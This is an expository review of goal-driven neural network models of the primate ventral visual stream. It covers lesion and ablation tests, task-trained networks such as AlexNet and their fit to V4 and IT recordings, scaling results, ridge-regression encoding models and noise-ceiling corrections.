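# Goal-driven network models of the brain and lesion tests of their internal units

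## Background: observing a network and intervening on it

A goal-driven model of the brain is an artificial neural network that researchers train to perform a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and only afterwards compare with recordings from a brain. Several such networks predict the responses of neurons in the visual system well, but this is a correlation and doesn't show which internal parts a network needs to perform its task. To test this, an experimenter can lesion the network by removing or silencing part of it, then measure the deficit, meaning the loss of performance. Neurologists have drawn conclusions from damaged brains since the nineteenth century, and many of the difficulties they met also arise with artificial networks.

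### Units, layers and training

A unit is the basic element of an artificial network. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. The result is a single number, the unit's activity:

activity = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s the weights and *b* the bias. A common choice of *f* returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019) describes the weighted sum as a comparison with a template. For inputs of a given overall strength, the sum is largest when the pattern of inputs matches the pattern of weights.

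Units form layers. In a feedforward network, each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Hidden layers would add nothing if *f* were a straight line, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. AlexNet, the 2012 network that popularized this approach, has eight layers. It takes a 227 by 227 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, and its last layer has 1,000 units, one per category of object. AlexNet is also convolutional, which means that a unit in an early layer responds to a small patch of the image and the network applies the same weights at every position. A template for a vertical edge therefore works anywhere in the image. Unlike feedforward networks, recurrent networks contain loops, as brains do.

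Training sets the weights, which start at random values. The network processes a small batch of images, and a cost function measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the output and computes, for every weight, the rate at which the cost would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the activity of the unit that sends the signal multiplied by the sensitivity of the cost to the receiving unit's input. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. No one specifies what the hidden units should respond to, because the cost function measures only the output, so researchers have to work out what each hidden unit does after training.

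### Recordings and the ventral stream

Neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell's output fibre. An electrode close to a neuron picks up its individual spikes, and researchers usually count them over tens or hundreds of milliseconds after a stimulus appears to get a firing rate. The count varies even when the same image is repeated, so they show each image many times and average the counts. Electrodes require surgery, so most of these recordings come from animals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which works in healthy people, measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It measures them in voxels, small blocks of tissue typically a few millimetres across. fMRI covers the whole brain, but in less detail than electrodes, because each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons over several seconds.

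Most goal-driven models of vision model the ventral stream, a chain of areas along the back and underside of the primate brain that supports object recognition. Signals travel from the retina through the thalamus to area V1, then to V2, V4 and finally inferior temporal cortex (IT). According to *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012), each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and activity that distinguishes between images has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after the image reaches the eye. Neurons in V1 respond to simple local features such as the orientation of a bar. Neurons in IT respond to more complex combinations of features, and they tend to respond most strongly to the same objects even when those objects move or change size. A typical IT neuron responds to many objects, so an object's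 identity can be read only from the population. A weighted sum of spike counts from a few hundred neurons is enough to tell objects apart.

That weighted sum resembles what a unit computes, but units are only loosely similar to neurons. A unit's activity is one exact number, comparable at best to a firing rate, while a neuron emits discrete spikes that vary considerably. A unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, whereas under Dale's law a neuron has the same chemical action at all its connections. Kriegeskorte and Golan note that network models typically ignore this rule. Learning may also differ. In *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) describe it as controversial whether the brain uses an algorithm like backpropagation. Modellers accept these simplifications because detailed simulations of single neurons have so far explained little about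 cognition, and because biological neurons could plausibly perform the same operations as units.

### Observation and intervention

Researchers can observe either kind of network by recording its activity and relating it to stimuli or behaviour. They can also intervene by changing the activity and measuring what follows.

Observing a system and intervening on it can lead to different conclusions. A barometer's needle reliably falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, because a drop in air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. Statisticians call the air pressure a confounder. *Identification of interacting neural populations* explains that two variables may correlate because a third drives both, and that if the third stays fixed, changing one of the pair does nothing to the other. This can happen in many ways in the brain. For example, two neurons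 may fire together because both receive input from a third that no electrode has reached.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) provide an example from outside the ventral stream in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. Their monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its direction with an eye movement. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose neurons gradually raise or lower their firing as evidence for a choice builds. For each neuron, they computed choice probability, which is roughly the chance of correctly guessing the animal's choice from that neuron's firing when the stimulus stays the same, with 0.5 as chance level. The mean was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so on observation alone LIP looks like the better candidate for where the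 decision happens.

The team then infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nearby neurons. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion direction by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance variation. Electrodes next to the injection site showed that the neurons had gone quiet, and in a separate task, when free to choose between two targets, the animals chose the one opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. A failed injection therefore cannot explain the difference between MT and LIP.

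Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, contested the conclusion that LIP plays no part. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in four monkeys, and followed the effect from trial to trial. In the first hundred trials, all four animals made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced area. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly vanished by the five hundredth, although the neurons were still silent, apparently because other parts of the brain had taken over. The role of LIP remains in some dispute, because Katz and colleagues had looked for such compensation and found no sign of it, and because the deficit Jeurissen and colleagues report is mainly a bias to one side, with inconsistent changes in sensitivity. The dispute does not affect the mismatch in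 the original experiment, where silencing the area whose activity best predicted the choice had the smaller effect.

### Where lesion evidence comes from

The lesion method entered modern neuroscience through two patients of the French surgeon Paul Broca. In 1861 Broca examined Leborgne, who for years had been able to produce only the syllable "tan". Leborgne died days later, and at autopsy Broca found damage on the surface of the left frontal lobe. Within months he met a second patient, Lelong, who could say only five words after a stroke and whose brain had damage in roughly the same place. Broca concluded that the fold damaged in both men is necessary for articulate speech. Lesion studies have used the same reasoning ever since. If an ability is missing when a part is damaged, researchers infer that the ability needs that part.

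Broca preserved both brains in alcohol without dissecting them, so researchers could re-examine them more than a century later. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007), in *Paul Broca's historic cases*, scanned them with high-resolution magnetic resonance imaging and found that the damage ran much deeper than Broca could see. In both brains it reached a large fibre tract that connects the front and back of the hemisphere, and in Lelong's it spared much of what neurologists now call Broca's area. Stroke damage does not follow the boundaries of the regions a researcher wants to test. Patients with damage confined to Broca's area usually recover their speech within weeks, so the deeper injury probably contributed to these two men's lasting loss of speech.

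Surgery on animals let experimenters choose where to make the damage. In monkeys, damage early in the ventral stream causes blindness in part of the visual field, whereas damage to IT can leave the animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart. DiCarlo and colleagues add that the IT deficits are not always severe, and that some experimenters have found none. They suspect this depends on the task, since a monkey may not need IT if it can solve the problem using a simpler visual cue.

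Permanent damage also gives the brain time to reorganise, and it rules out testing the same animal intact again. Reversible silencing avoids part of this problem. Muscimol, for example, wears off. Chemogenetic methods, which Jeurissen and colleagues used in one of their monkeys, give neurons an artificial receptor so that a later drug injection inhibits them. Optogenetic methods do something similar with light. In people, a magnetic pulse through the skull can briefly disrupt a patch of cortex and so disrupt abilities such as telling faces apart. These methods are still imprecise. Katz and colleagues estimated that each of their injections silenced a sphere of tissue about 2.5 millimetres in radius.

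### Why artificial networks suit the method

An artificial network removes most of these practical obstacles. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a comparison of the two kinds of research, notes that an experimenter can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and can return later to exactly the same units. The experimenter also has all the weights, which give the strength of every connection, while a wiring diagram shows only which connections exist. To lesion a unit, the experimenter typically sets its activity to zero, runs the test images again and compares the scores. Undoing the change restores the network exactly. Because the weights stay fixed during the test, the network cannot relearn as the monkeys seem to have done, although other units may already carry the same information.

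Machine-learning researchers call this procedure ablation, and it is one of several methods they share with neuroscientists. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes how such methods passed between the two fields. Neuroscientists had long characterised a neuron by the stimulus that drives it most strongly. Machine-learning researchers adapted the idea to units by adjusting an image step by step to maximise a chosen unit's activity. The resulting images show edges for early layers, textures for middle ones and object-like forms for the last. Machine-learning researchers also adapted ablation from neuroscience. Silencing one neuron at a time is barely feasible in a living brain but routine in a network, and researchers had already used it to test whether units with a clear preference matter more than the rest.

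Comparing whole populations required other tools, because units and neurons don't come in matched pairs. Even two artificial networks that differ only in their random starting weights can develop different individual units, though their populations as a whole represent overlapping sets of features. Representational similarity analysis avoids the need for matching. It measures how similarly each system responds to each pair of stimuli, then compares the two sets of similarities. Neuroscientists devised it to compare different kinds of brain measurements, and it applies to a network layer without change. Linear regression can also link the two systems by predicting each neuron's responses from a weighted sum of the units' responses.

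Barrett and colleagues are hopeful about this exchange but cautious about what it can deliver. They consider it unsettled whether artificial and biological networks use similar representations and algorithms, and they warn that an analysis suited to one may not suit the other. They also observe that researchers can have complete access to a network without fully understanding it. AlexNet has some 60 million adjustable parameters, all open to inspection, but nobody can tell from them how it recognises a dog. Similarly, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a full map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour.

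Kriegeskorte and Golan stress that a network can equal people at a task without being a good model of how people do it. Evidence about the network's inner workings does not show that it resembles the brain either. A lesion might show exactly which units a network depends on even though the brain solves the task in another way. Conversely, the units that closely predict recordings from IT might contribute little to the network's own answers. Anyone who proposes a goal-driven model therefore has to establish separately whether it matches the brain and what its units do.

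## Building a brain model by training it on a task

An encoding model takes a stimulus and predicts the neural response to it. Researchers could build one by hand for V1 because neurons there respond to edges at particular orientations. They could combine a set of edge templates with a few simple operations, such as thresholds, and predict the responses fairly well. Nobody knew which templates to use for V4 or IT. The best-known attempt to model these areas, HMAX, is a layered network whose designers took many of its settings from the physiology of the ventral stream. It reproduced some properties of IT neurons, including tolerance to changes in an object's position and size, but it didn't group images by category as the IT population does.

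The other option was to fit a deep network directly to recordings, but there was too little data. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has over 23 million adjustable parameters, as Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) note in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. At the time, experiments with single electrodes or fMRI could measure responses to perhaps 1,000 images, and those with electrode arrays to about 10,000. Networks with several layers overfitted such small samples, so they reproduced the responses used for fitting but explained little of the responses to new images.

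Goal-driven modelling gets around this shortage by training mostly on other data. People can label photographs much faster than electrodes can record responses to them, and by 2012 the ImageNet collection provided 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. A network can learn to recognise objects from those labels, so the scarce recordings can be used to test it.

### The procedure

The modeller starts by choosing an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, which units connect to which, and how large a patch of the image each unit receives. Some restriction is essential. Doerig and colleagues calculate that even eight units can be wired together in about 18 quintillion ways if each possible connection is either present or absent. Convolution is one such restriction, because it uses the same weights at every position in the image. The brain has no obvious way to copy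 connection strengths from one part of the visual field to another, but experience with similar objects in every position might lead neurons to develop similar templates anyway.

The modeller next chooses a task, which should be one that the animal has to solve. For the ventral stream, this is usually naming the object in a photograph. The choice amounts to a hypothesis about what the brain area is for. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights until the network does the task well, and the modeller freezes them.

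The modeller uses the neural recordings only after training. The network is shown the images the animal saw, and the activity of every unit in a layer is recorded. For each neuron, a regression finds the weighted sum of those units that best matches the neuron's responses to some of the images. The score depends on how well this sum predicts the neuron's responses to the rest. Only the weights in this sum are fitted to neural data, so if a hidden layer resembles a brain area, the resemblance must come mainly from the architecture, the task and the training images.

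Modellers judge the finished network by three criteria. It must accept any stimulus of the relevant kind, so a model of vision has to work on any image, not just the bars or curves of one experiment. Its parts must map onto identifiable parts of the brain, for example one layer to V4 and a later one to IT. And it must predict how arbitrarily chosen neurons in each of those areas respond to each stimulus. These criteria can conflict. For example, insisting on matching the brain's finest details may produce a model that does not work on photographs.

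### The founding experiments

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, by Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), established the approach. Two macaques viewed 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. Every image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as faces, chairs or boats, against an unrelated background, and the objects varied in position, size and angle. Electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, and each site could pool the spikes of several neighbouring neurons.

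The team first compared nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks with one to three layers. It gave them random weights instead of training them by backpropagation, and varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the patch each unit receives. About a third of the networks came from random sampling, a third from a search for good categorisation, and a third from a search for good prediction of IT. Networks that categorised better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 in the random group and 0.78 in the group selected for categorisation. The best networks selected for categorisation predicted IT as well as those selected for predicting it, even though their search had used no neural data. But selecting for IT prediction did not produce the best categorisers.

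Yamins and colleagues then searched for a stronger network, using a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. The resulting network had four layers and matched human accuracy on the test images. After correction for variation between repeats of the same image, its top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the variance in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Categorisation performance and IT prediction correlated at 0.87 across successive versions from the search, earlier models and simple controls. Many of these points are stages of a single search and so are not independent, which makes the correlation less impressive than it looks.

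The network captured something about IT beyond object category. Many IT neurons respond more to some categories than to others, so category alone might predict their responses. However, "ideal observers", hypothetical models that receive the correct labels directly, predicted IT responses better than chance but much worse than the network did.

The V4 results are even harder to attribute to category, because the ideal observers explained almost none of the variance there. The network's third layer explained 51.7 per cent, more than its first or top layer and more than the 34.1 per cent explained by a hand-designed model of V2. In contrast, each successive layer predicted IT better than the last. Nobody had trained the network to develop an intermediate stage like V4. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) reports the same order in a later network, where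 the first half of the layers fits V4 better and the second half fits IT better.

In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) used representational similarity analysis to compare 37 model representations with fMRI from human IT and recordings from monkey IT. AlexNet matched human IT better than any other model they tested. Its correlation with human IT rose from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.24 in the seventh, then fell to 0.13 in the output layer. The noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach given the noise in the data, was estimated at between 0.26 and 0.48, so even the best layer fell just below the lower estimate.

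AlexNet's layers fell short mainly in how they grouped images by category. Human and monkey IT both separate animate from inanimate things and group human faces with animal faces, and AlexNet's layers did this more weakly. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained simple classifiers on the seventh layer to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. They then combined the classifiers' outputs with the network's layers, using weights fitted to the human data. The correlation on images left out of the fitting rose to 0.38, within the range of the ceiling. The same procedure did not help the 27 models with little or no training on labels, which suggests that those models lacked the necessary features altogether.

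However, the title's contrast between supervised and unsupervised models was too strong. AlexNet was the only deep network in the comparison trained on more than a million images, so its advantage could have come from its depth or the amount of training as much as from the labels. Later networks trained without labels have done about as well (see the results for V4 below).

The procedure also applies outside vision. A model of hearing takes sounds as input and might be trained to recognise words or speakers. For language, a network typically learns to predict the next word of a text, and researchers compare its layers with brain recordings from people who are reading or listening. Doerig and colleagues list further work on memory, decision-making and the control of movement. The architecture has to suit the domain. Convolution, for instance, makes little sense for smell, which has no equivalent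 of an object moving across the visual field.

### Which tasks predict V1 and V4

If the choice of task is a hypothesis about an area's function, researchers can test it by training the same network on different tasks. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) used 23 existing networks that shared one architecture and one set of training images. The tasks included classifying objects and scenes, estimating depth, finding edges and filling in missing parts of an image. They compared the networks with recordings from 342 neurons in V1 and 202 in V4 of two macaques.

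Networks trained on tasks that concern meaning predicted V4 responses best. The correlation between predicted and average measured responses was 0.412 for the network trained to classify scenes and 0.409 for the one trained to classify objects. Networks trained on tasks that involve three-dimensional shape came next. Those trained to find edges or distinctive points in the flat image did no better than a network with random weights.

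The task mattered much less in V1. Networks trained to label regions by meaning, estimate distance, or divide the flat image into regions all scored about 0.69. This fits the older view that V1's output serves many kinds of visual processing.

A good score for one task doesn't rule out the others, because different tasks can lead to overlapping features. Cadena and colleagues therefore predicted each neuron's responses from two networks at once. Every pair did better than either network alone, and in V4 the average gain over the better network was 3.9 per cent. So the networks trained on depth or shape captured something that a single classification network missed. But scene and object classification together reached 0.432, almost the same as the best pair (0.433), and adding a third task improved this by about 1 per cent at most. V4's sensitivity to solid shape could therefore be a by-product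 of learning to classify.

The training images mattered as well as the task. Networks trained on ImageNet, whatever their architecture, predicted V4 responses better than all 23 of the others. One of them, SimCLR, learns without labels and did about as well as a network of the same architecture trained with labels. The top score, 0.479, came from a network trained to give the same answer when someone slightly alters the pixels to cause an error. Moving to this network improved the prediction more than switching between the better tasks did. The scores for V4 were also low in absolute terms, so the ranking of tasks is more informative than the size of any one score. The best of the 23 networks explained only 12.5 per cent of the explainable variance in V4, against about 50 per cent in V1. Cadena and colleagues attribute this partly to showing images in rapid succession, so that responses to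 one image overlapped with responses to the next, and partly to the mismatch between the training images and those the monkeys saw.

Prediction may be a better task than recognition for training a model of V1. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (2023) describes a network that learns, without labels, to predict the next moment of a video from the moments before it. The network predicted V1 responses to films of natural scenes as well as or better than networks trained to recognise images. A version with recurrent connections, described in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026), also reproduced the sensitivity to overall motion that appears along the pathway from V1 to MT. Animals need to anticipate what they will see even when they cannot name it, and they can check their predictions against what they see next, without a teacher.

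### Whether better performance still brings a better match

The correlation found in 2014 suggested that engineers would improve models of the brain as a side effect of improving image recognition, since networks that recognised objects better also predicted the brain better. This was true for several years, but then better object recognition stopped bringing better predictions of the brain.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) document the change in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They began with Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they match neural and behavioural data, including the IT recordings from the 2014 experiment. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet predicted IT better up to about 70 per cent accuracy, where the best models explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above that level, more accurate networks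 predicted IT worse. A second set of IT recordings showed a similar reversal across hundreds of networks. EVA-02, a 2023 network that exceeds human accuracy on ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues' explanation is that the most accurate networks rely on different visual cues from people. In an online game, people marked the parts of each photograph they considered important for recognising the object. The group compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then dropped sharply as networks began to use background textures and even watermarks. When the group trained networks to use the regions people had marked, the match to IT improved. This supports the explanation, but the training required human guidance, which the original procedure does not.

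Networks collected from the internet differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell from them what caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) instead trained more than 600 networks themselves for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, varying the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of images. They scored each network on V1, V2, V4 and IT, and also on behaviour, meaning whether it confuses the same objects as primates do. With *C* as the computation spent on training, in units of 10 trillion operations, the scores followed these curves:

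neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 / *C*^0.16

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 / *C*^0.06

The neural match levels off at 0.48, however much computation goes into training. The behavioural match has no such limit below a perfect score of 1, but its exponent of 0.06 means that halving the remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times more computation. The prediction of near-perfect behaviour therefore rests on a long extrapolation. Extra training improved the match most for IT and least for V1 and V2. Adding images helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that to get the best match for a given amount of computation *C*, the number of images should grow as about *C*^0.7 and the number of parameters as about *C*^0.3.

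*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) found that the match levelled off in all eight data sets it checked, including electrode recordings from monkeys and several kinds of measurement from people. This suggests that the limit is not a quirk of a few data sets. Differences between architectures were large after short training but shrank with longer training. Large networks released by other groups followed the same curves. The study found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues had found a decline.

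The plateau is therefore better supported than the decline, which may depend on the choice of networks and recordings. On either account, greater accuracy no longer brings a noticeably better model of the visual system. Doerig and colleagues had argued generally that a failure like this should guide the next round of models, and that researchers should abandon the approach only if it stops producing new predictions that turn out to be correct. Linsley and colleagues similarly want vision scientists to train networks on data closer to what animals experience, instead of adopting whatever performs best in engineering.

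### Training networks on neural responses

Larger datasets have revived the practice of training networks directly to predict brain responses, which goal-driven modelling had replaced. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains fMRI responses to some 70,000 photographs, enough to train a modest network from random starting weights on that task alone.

In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained one network for each of four human brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies, written words and places, using data from four people. On photographs held back for testing, the networks reached about 65 per cent of the noise ceiling, as did a comparable network trained on ImageNet. When the researchers fitted the final weighted sum to a new person with only 100 photographs, the networks for faces, bodies and places reached more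 than 78 per cent of their eventual performance, compared with 60 to 67 per cent for the ImageNet network.

No one had given these networks any category labels, yet they became selective for categories. Khosla and Wehbe measured this by finding the part of an image that drove the predicted response of each voxel and checking how far it overlapped with labelled objects. The score is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. In the network for the face region, the best match was "head", with a median overlap of about 0.13. (The image collection had no separate label for faces.)

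They then removed every photograph containing a person from the training set and retrained the network. Its predicted responses were still selective for heads, although it had never received an image of a human face or body. The median overlap fell to about 0.08, but the number of head-selective voxels fell only from 2,192 to 1,935. The result was similar when they removed animals too. Images generated to maximize the predicted responses contained concentric circles, which also activate the real face region.

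Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the region responds to general visual patterns that faces happen to have, and doesn't contain machinery reserved for faces. The experiment shows that responses to other things carry enough information to predict the response to faces. It is weaker evidence of how the region came to be that way. The network had never received a face, but the people in the scanner had been looking at faces all their lives, and that experience may have shaped how their brains responded to clocks and plates.

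Training a network on neural data doesn't guarantee that it computes responses the way the brain does, either. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examines a large network that other researchers had trained to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice watching videos. The network predicts this activity very well, and a recurrent stage in the middle separates different moving patterns much as mouse V1 does. But the early stages contain a large group of units that stay active whatever the pattern or its direction, and the mouse retina has no such cells. Near the output, the units fall into many separate clusters with almost identical responses within each one, whereas the responses of cells in mouse V1 vary continuously.

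Training a network on a task also gives a possible explanation of why a brain area responds as it does, namely that the task requires those responses. A network fitted directly to the responses doesn't provide one, so researchers have to study it afterwards, much as they would study the brain area itself.

Researchers can combine the methods by training a network on a task and then adjusting it with neural data. Gokce and colleagues did this while continuing to train on ImageNet, so that the network would still recognise objects. For one mid-sized network, the average neural match rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Adjusting a network with one data set usually improved its predictions for others, even when one came from fMRI and the other from electrodes on the scalp. For most data sets, the benefit kept growing as more recordings were added,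 up to all those available.

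## Fitting model units to recorded neurons

The weighted sum that links a trained network to a recorded neuron often has more weights than there are images for fitting them, so the score depends heavily on how researchers choose the weights.

### One fit from start to finish

Suppose a monkey views 1,200 images several times each while an electrode records one IT neuron. Averaging the repeats leaves one number per image. The researchers then show the same images to the network and record the activity of every unit in one layer, perhaps 5,000 of them. If *r*(*x*) is the neuron's average response to image *x*, and *m*ᵢ(*x*) is the activity of unit *i*, they look for weights *c*ᵢ such that

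*r*(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *m*ᵢ(*x*)

They use 1,000 images to find the weights and put the other 200 aside for the test.

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error. With 5,000 weights and only 1,000 images, however, countless sets of weights reproduce the training responses exactly, noise included, and most of them predict new images poorly. Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* recommends ridge regression to limit this overfitting. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, so it minimises

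Σₓ [*r*(*x*) − Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *m*ᵢ(*x*)]² + *α* Σᵢ *c*ᵢ²

The first term is the squared error over the training images. The second is *α* times the sum of the squared weights, where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. For a single unit, the solution is *c* = Σ*mr* / (Σ*m*² + *α*). If Σ*mr* is 20 and Σ*m*² is 10, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 when *α* is 10.

When two units have identical activity, ridge regression divides the weight equally between them, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. In a layer with many similar units, each may therefore get a small weight even if its activity closely follows the neuron's.

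Researchers choose *α* by cross-validation. They leave out some of the training images, fit the weights to the rest with each candidate value, and keep the value that best predicts responses to the images left out. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this for voxels that respond to sound. They left out each of the 83 training sounds in turn and tried 81 values of *α* between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁴⁰. The range has to be wide because the best value depends on the number of units and the scale of their activity. Rokem and Kay (2020), in *Fractional ridge regression*, replaced *α* with a fraction between 0 and 1, where 1 means no penalty and 0 shrinks every weight to zero. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* uses this version with fractions from 0.1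 to 1, spaced more finely above 0.9.

Each neuron or voxel gets its own weights, which lets researchers map how the features that matter vary across the brain, as Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) explain in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*. Researchers often use the same layer for a whole brain area. They repeat the fit for every layer and keep the one that predicts best, again without looking at the test images. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used 1,000 images to fit the weights, another 1,000 to choose the layer and a separate 515 to compute the final score.

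Several layers often predict neural responses about equally well, so researchers have some choice in which one to use. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, a late convolutional layer predicted IT best, but the later analyses used a neighbouring layer because it did about as well with fewer units.

Finally, the researchers predict the neuron's responses to the 200 test images and compare them with the measured ones. They can report either the correlation or *R*², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, distinguish three ways predictions can go wrong: the average may be off, the fluctuations may be too large or too small, or they may come at the wrong times. Correlation detects only the last kind of error. Predictions that double every response's deviation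 from the mean have a correlation of 1 with the responses but an *R*² of 0. The median score over all recorded neurons is the layer's linear predictivity for that brain area.

The score also depends on which images are in the test set. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, an early comparison of networks with IT recordings, therefore fitted on a random 80 per cent of the data, tested on the remaining 20 per cent, and repeated this with ten random divisions.

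### The noise ceiling

Averaging a few repeats of each image removes only some of the noise in a neuron's responses, and no model can predict the remaining noise from the stimulus. Schoppe and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a poor model of a reliable one. The noise ceiling is an estimate of how well a perfect model would score, which makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

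To estimate it, researchers randomly divide the repeats of each image into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. This correlation, *ρ*, is the split-half reliability. It underestimates the reliability of the full average, because each half contains only half the repeats. The Spearman-Brown correction makes up for this:

reliability of the full average = 2*ρ* / (1 + *ρ*)

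If the split-half reliability is 0.6, the correction gives 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. To see why, let *S* be the variance in the neuron's true responses across images and *h* the variance of the noise in each half. The two halves correlate at *S* / (*S* + *h*), which is 0.6 when *h* is two thirds of *S*. Averaging the two halves cuts the noise variance to one third of *S*, so the true responses make up 1 / (1 + ⅓) = 0.75 of the total variance.

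Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the measured averages. If their scale is right, they explain 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance. A perfect model would explain 0.75, so the normalised score is 0.36 / 0.75 = 0.48, which means the model explains slightly less than half of the variance that a perfect model would.

The same calculation works with correlations, but the ceiling is then the square root of the reliability, √0.75, or about 0.87. A perfect model's predictions would correlate better with the data than one noisy measurement correlates with another, because the predictions contain no noise. Dividing 0.6 by 0.87 gives about 0.69, which is 0.48 when squared. A common mistake is to omit the square root, which is easy to do because the reliability is itself a correlation. Dividing 0.6 by 0.75 gives 0.80 and makes the model look much closer to perfect. Van Bree and colleagues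 (2025) surveyed the literature in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* and concluded that omitting the square root is the most common way of reading a split-half ceiling.

A result can also be misread when the ceiling is correct. *TRIBE* (2025) describes a model that predicts fMRI responses to films, with a ceiling estimated from two films that each participant watched twice. The ceiling formula correctly includes the square root, and the normalised correlation is 0.54. The paper interprets this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is about 29 per cent.

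The ceiling is itself an estimate, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is likely to be wrong. The split-half method assumes that the true response is the same on every repeat. If it changes, for instance because an image has become familiar, the method counts the change as noise and sets the ceiling too low, so a model looks better than it is. This error shrinks with more repeats, and is usually more serious when the "repeats" come from different people, whose brains differ in ways that a model fitted to each person could capture. Slow drifts in the recording can instead raise the ceiling, because the method counts noise shared between repeats as signal.

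When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised one, which would be 0.36 to 0.48 in the example above.

*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* omits the noise-ceiling correction when comparing models, on the grounds that it rescales every model's score equally and so can't change their order. This is true for a single neuron, but the correction can change the order when researchers average over neurons with different ceilings, because dividing by the ceiling gives noisier neurons more weight.

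### Why researchers use a weighted sum

A thought experiment about two monkeys justifies fitting thousands of weights, which may otherwise seem to give the model too much flexibility. If researchers could record every neuron in IT in both monkeys, they would probably not find a match in the second monkey for each neuron in the first, because development and experience differ and the same information can be spread over neurons in different ways. The first monkey might have one neuron that responds to roundness and one that responds to redness, while the second has one that responds to their sum and one that responds to their difference. Simple weighted sums convert either pair into the other, so both monkeys have the same information in an equally accessible form. If weighted sums are enough to relate the neurons of two monkeys, it is reasonable to allow them between a model and a monkey.

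The thought experiment also gives a reason not to allow mappings more flexible than a weighted sum. If only a complicated nonlinear function could relate the two recordings, researchers would have to doubt whether they came from the same area. A sufficiently flexible function could even compute IT responses directly from the image's pixels, and then researchers would learn nothing about the model's layer from a good prediction. A weighted sum can't do this because it can only recombine features that the layer already contains.

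### Stricter maps

Weighted sums can still hide differences between a layer and a brain area. The strictest alternative is one-to-one matching, which pairs each unit with a single neuron and measures how strongly their responses correlate. Two populations match under this method only if they contain the same individual response patterns, in any order. The two monkeys would therefore count as different, because one has mixed neurons and the other has unmixed neurons.

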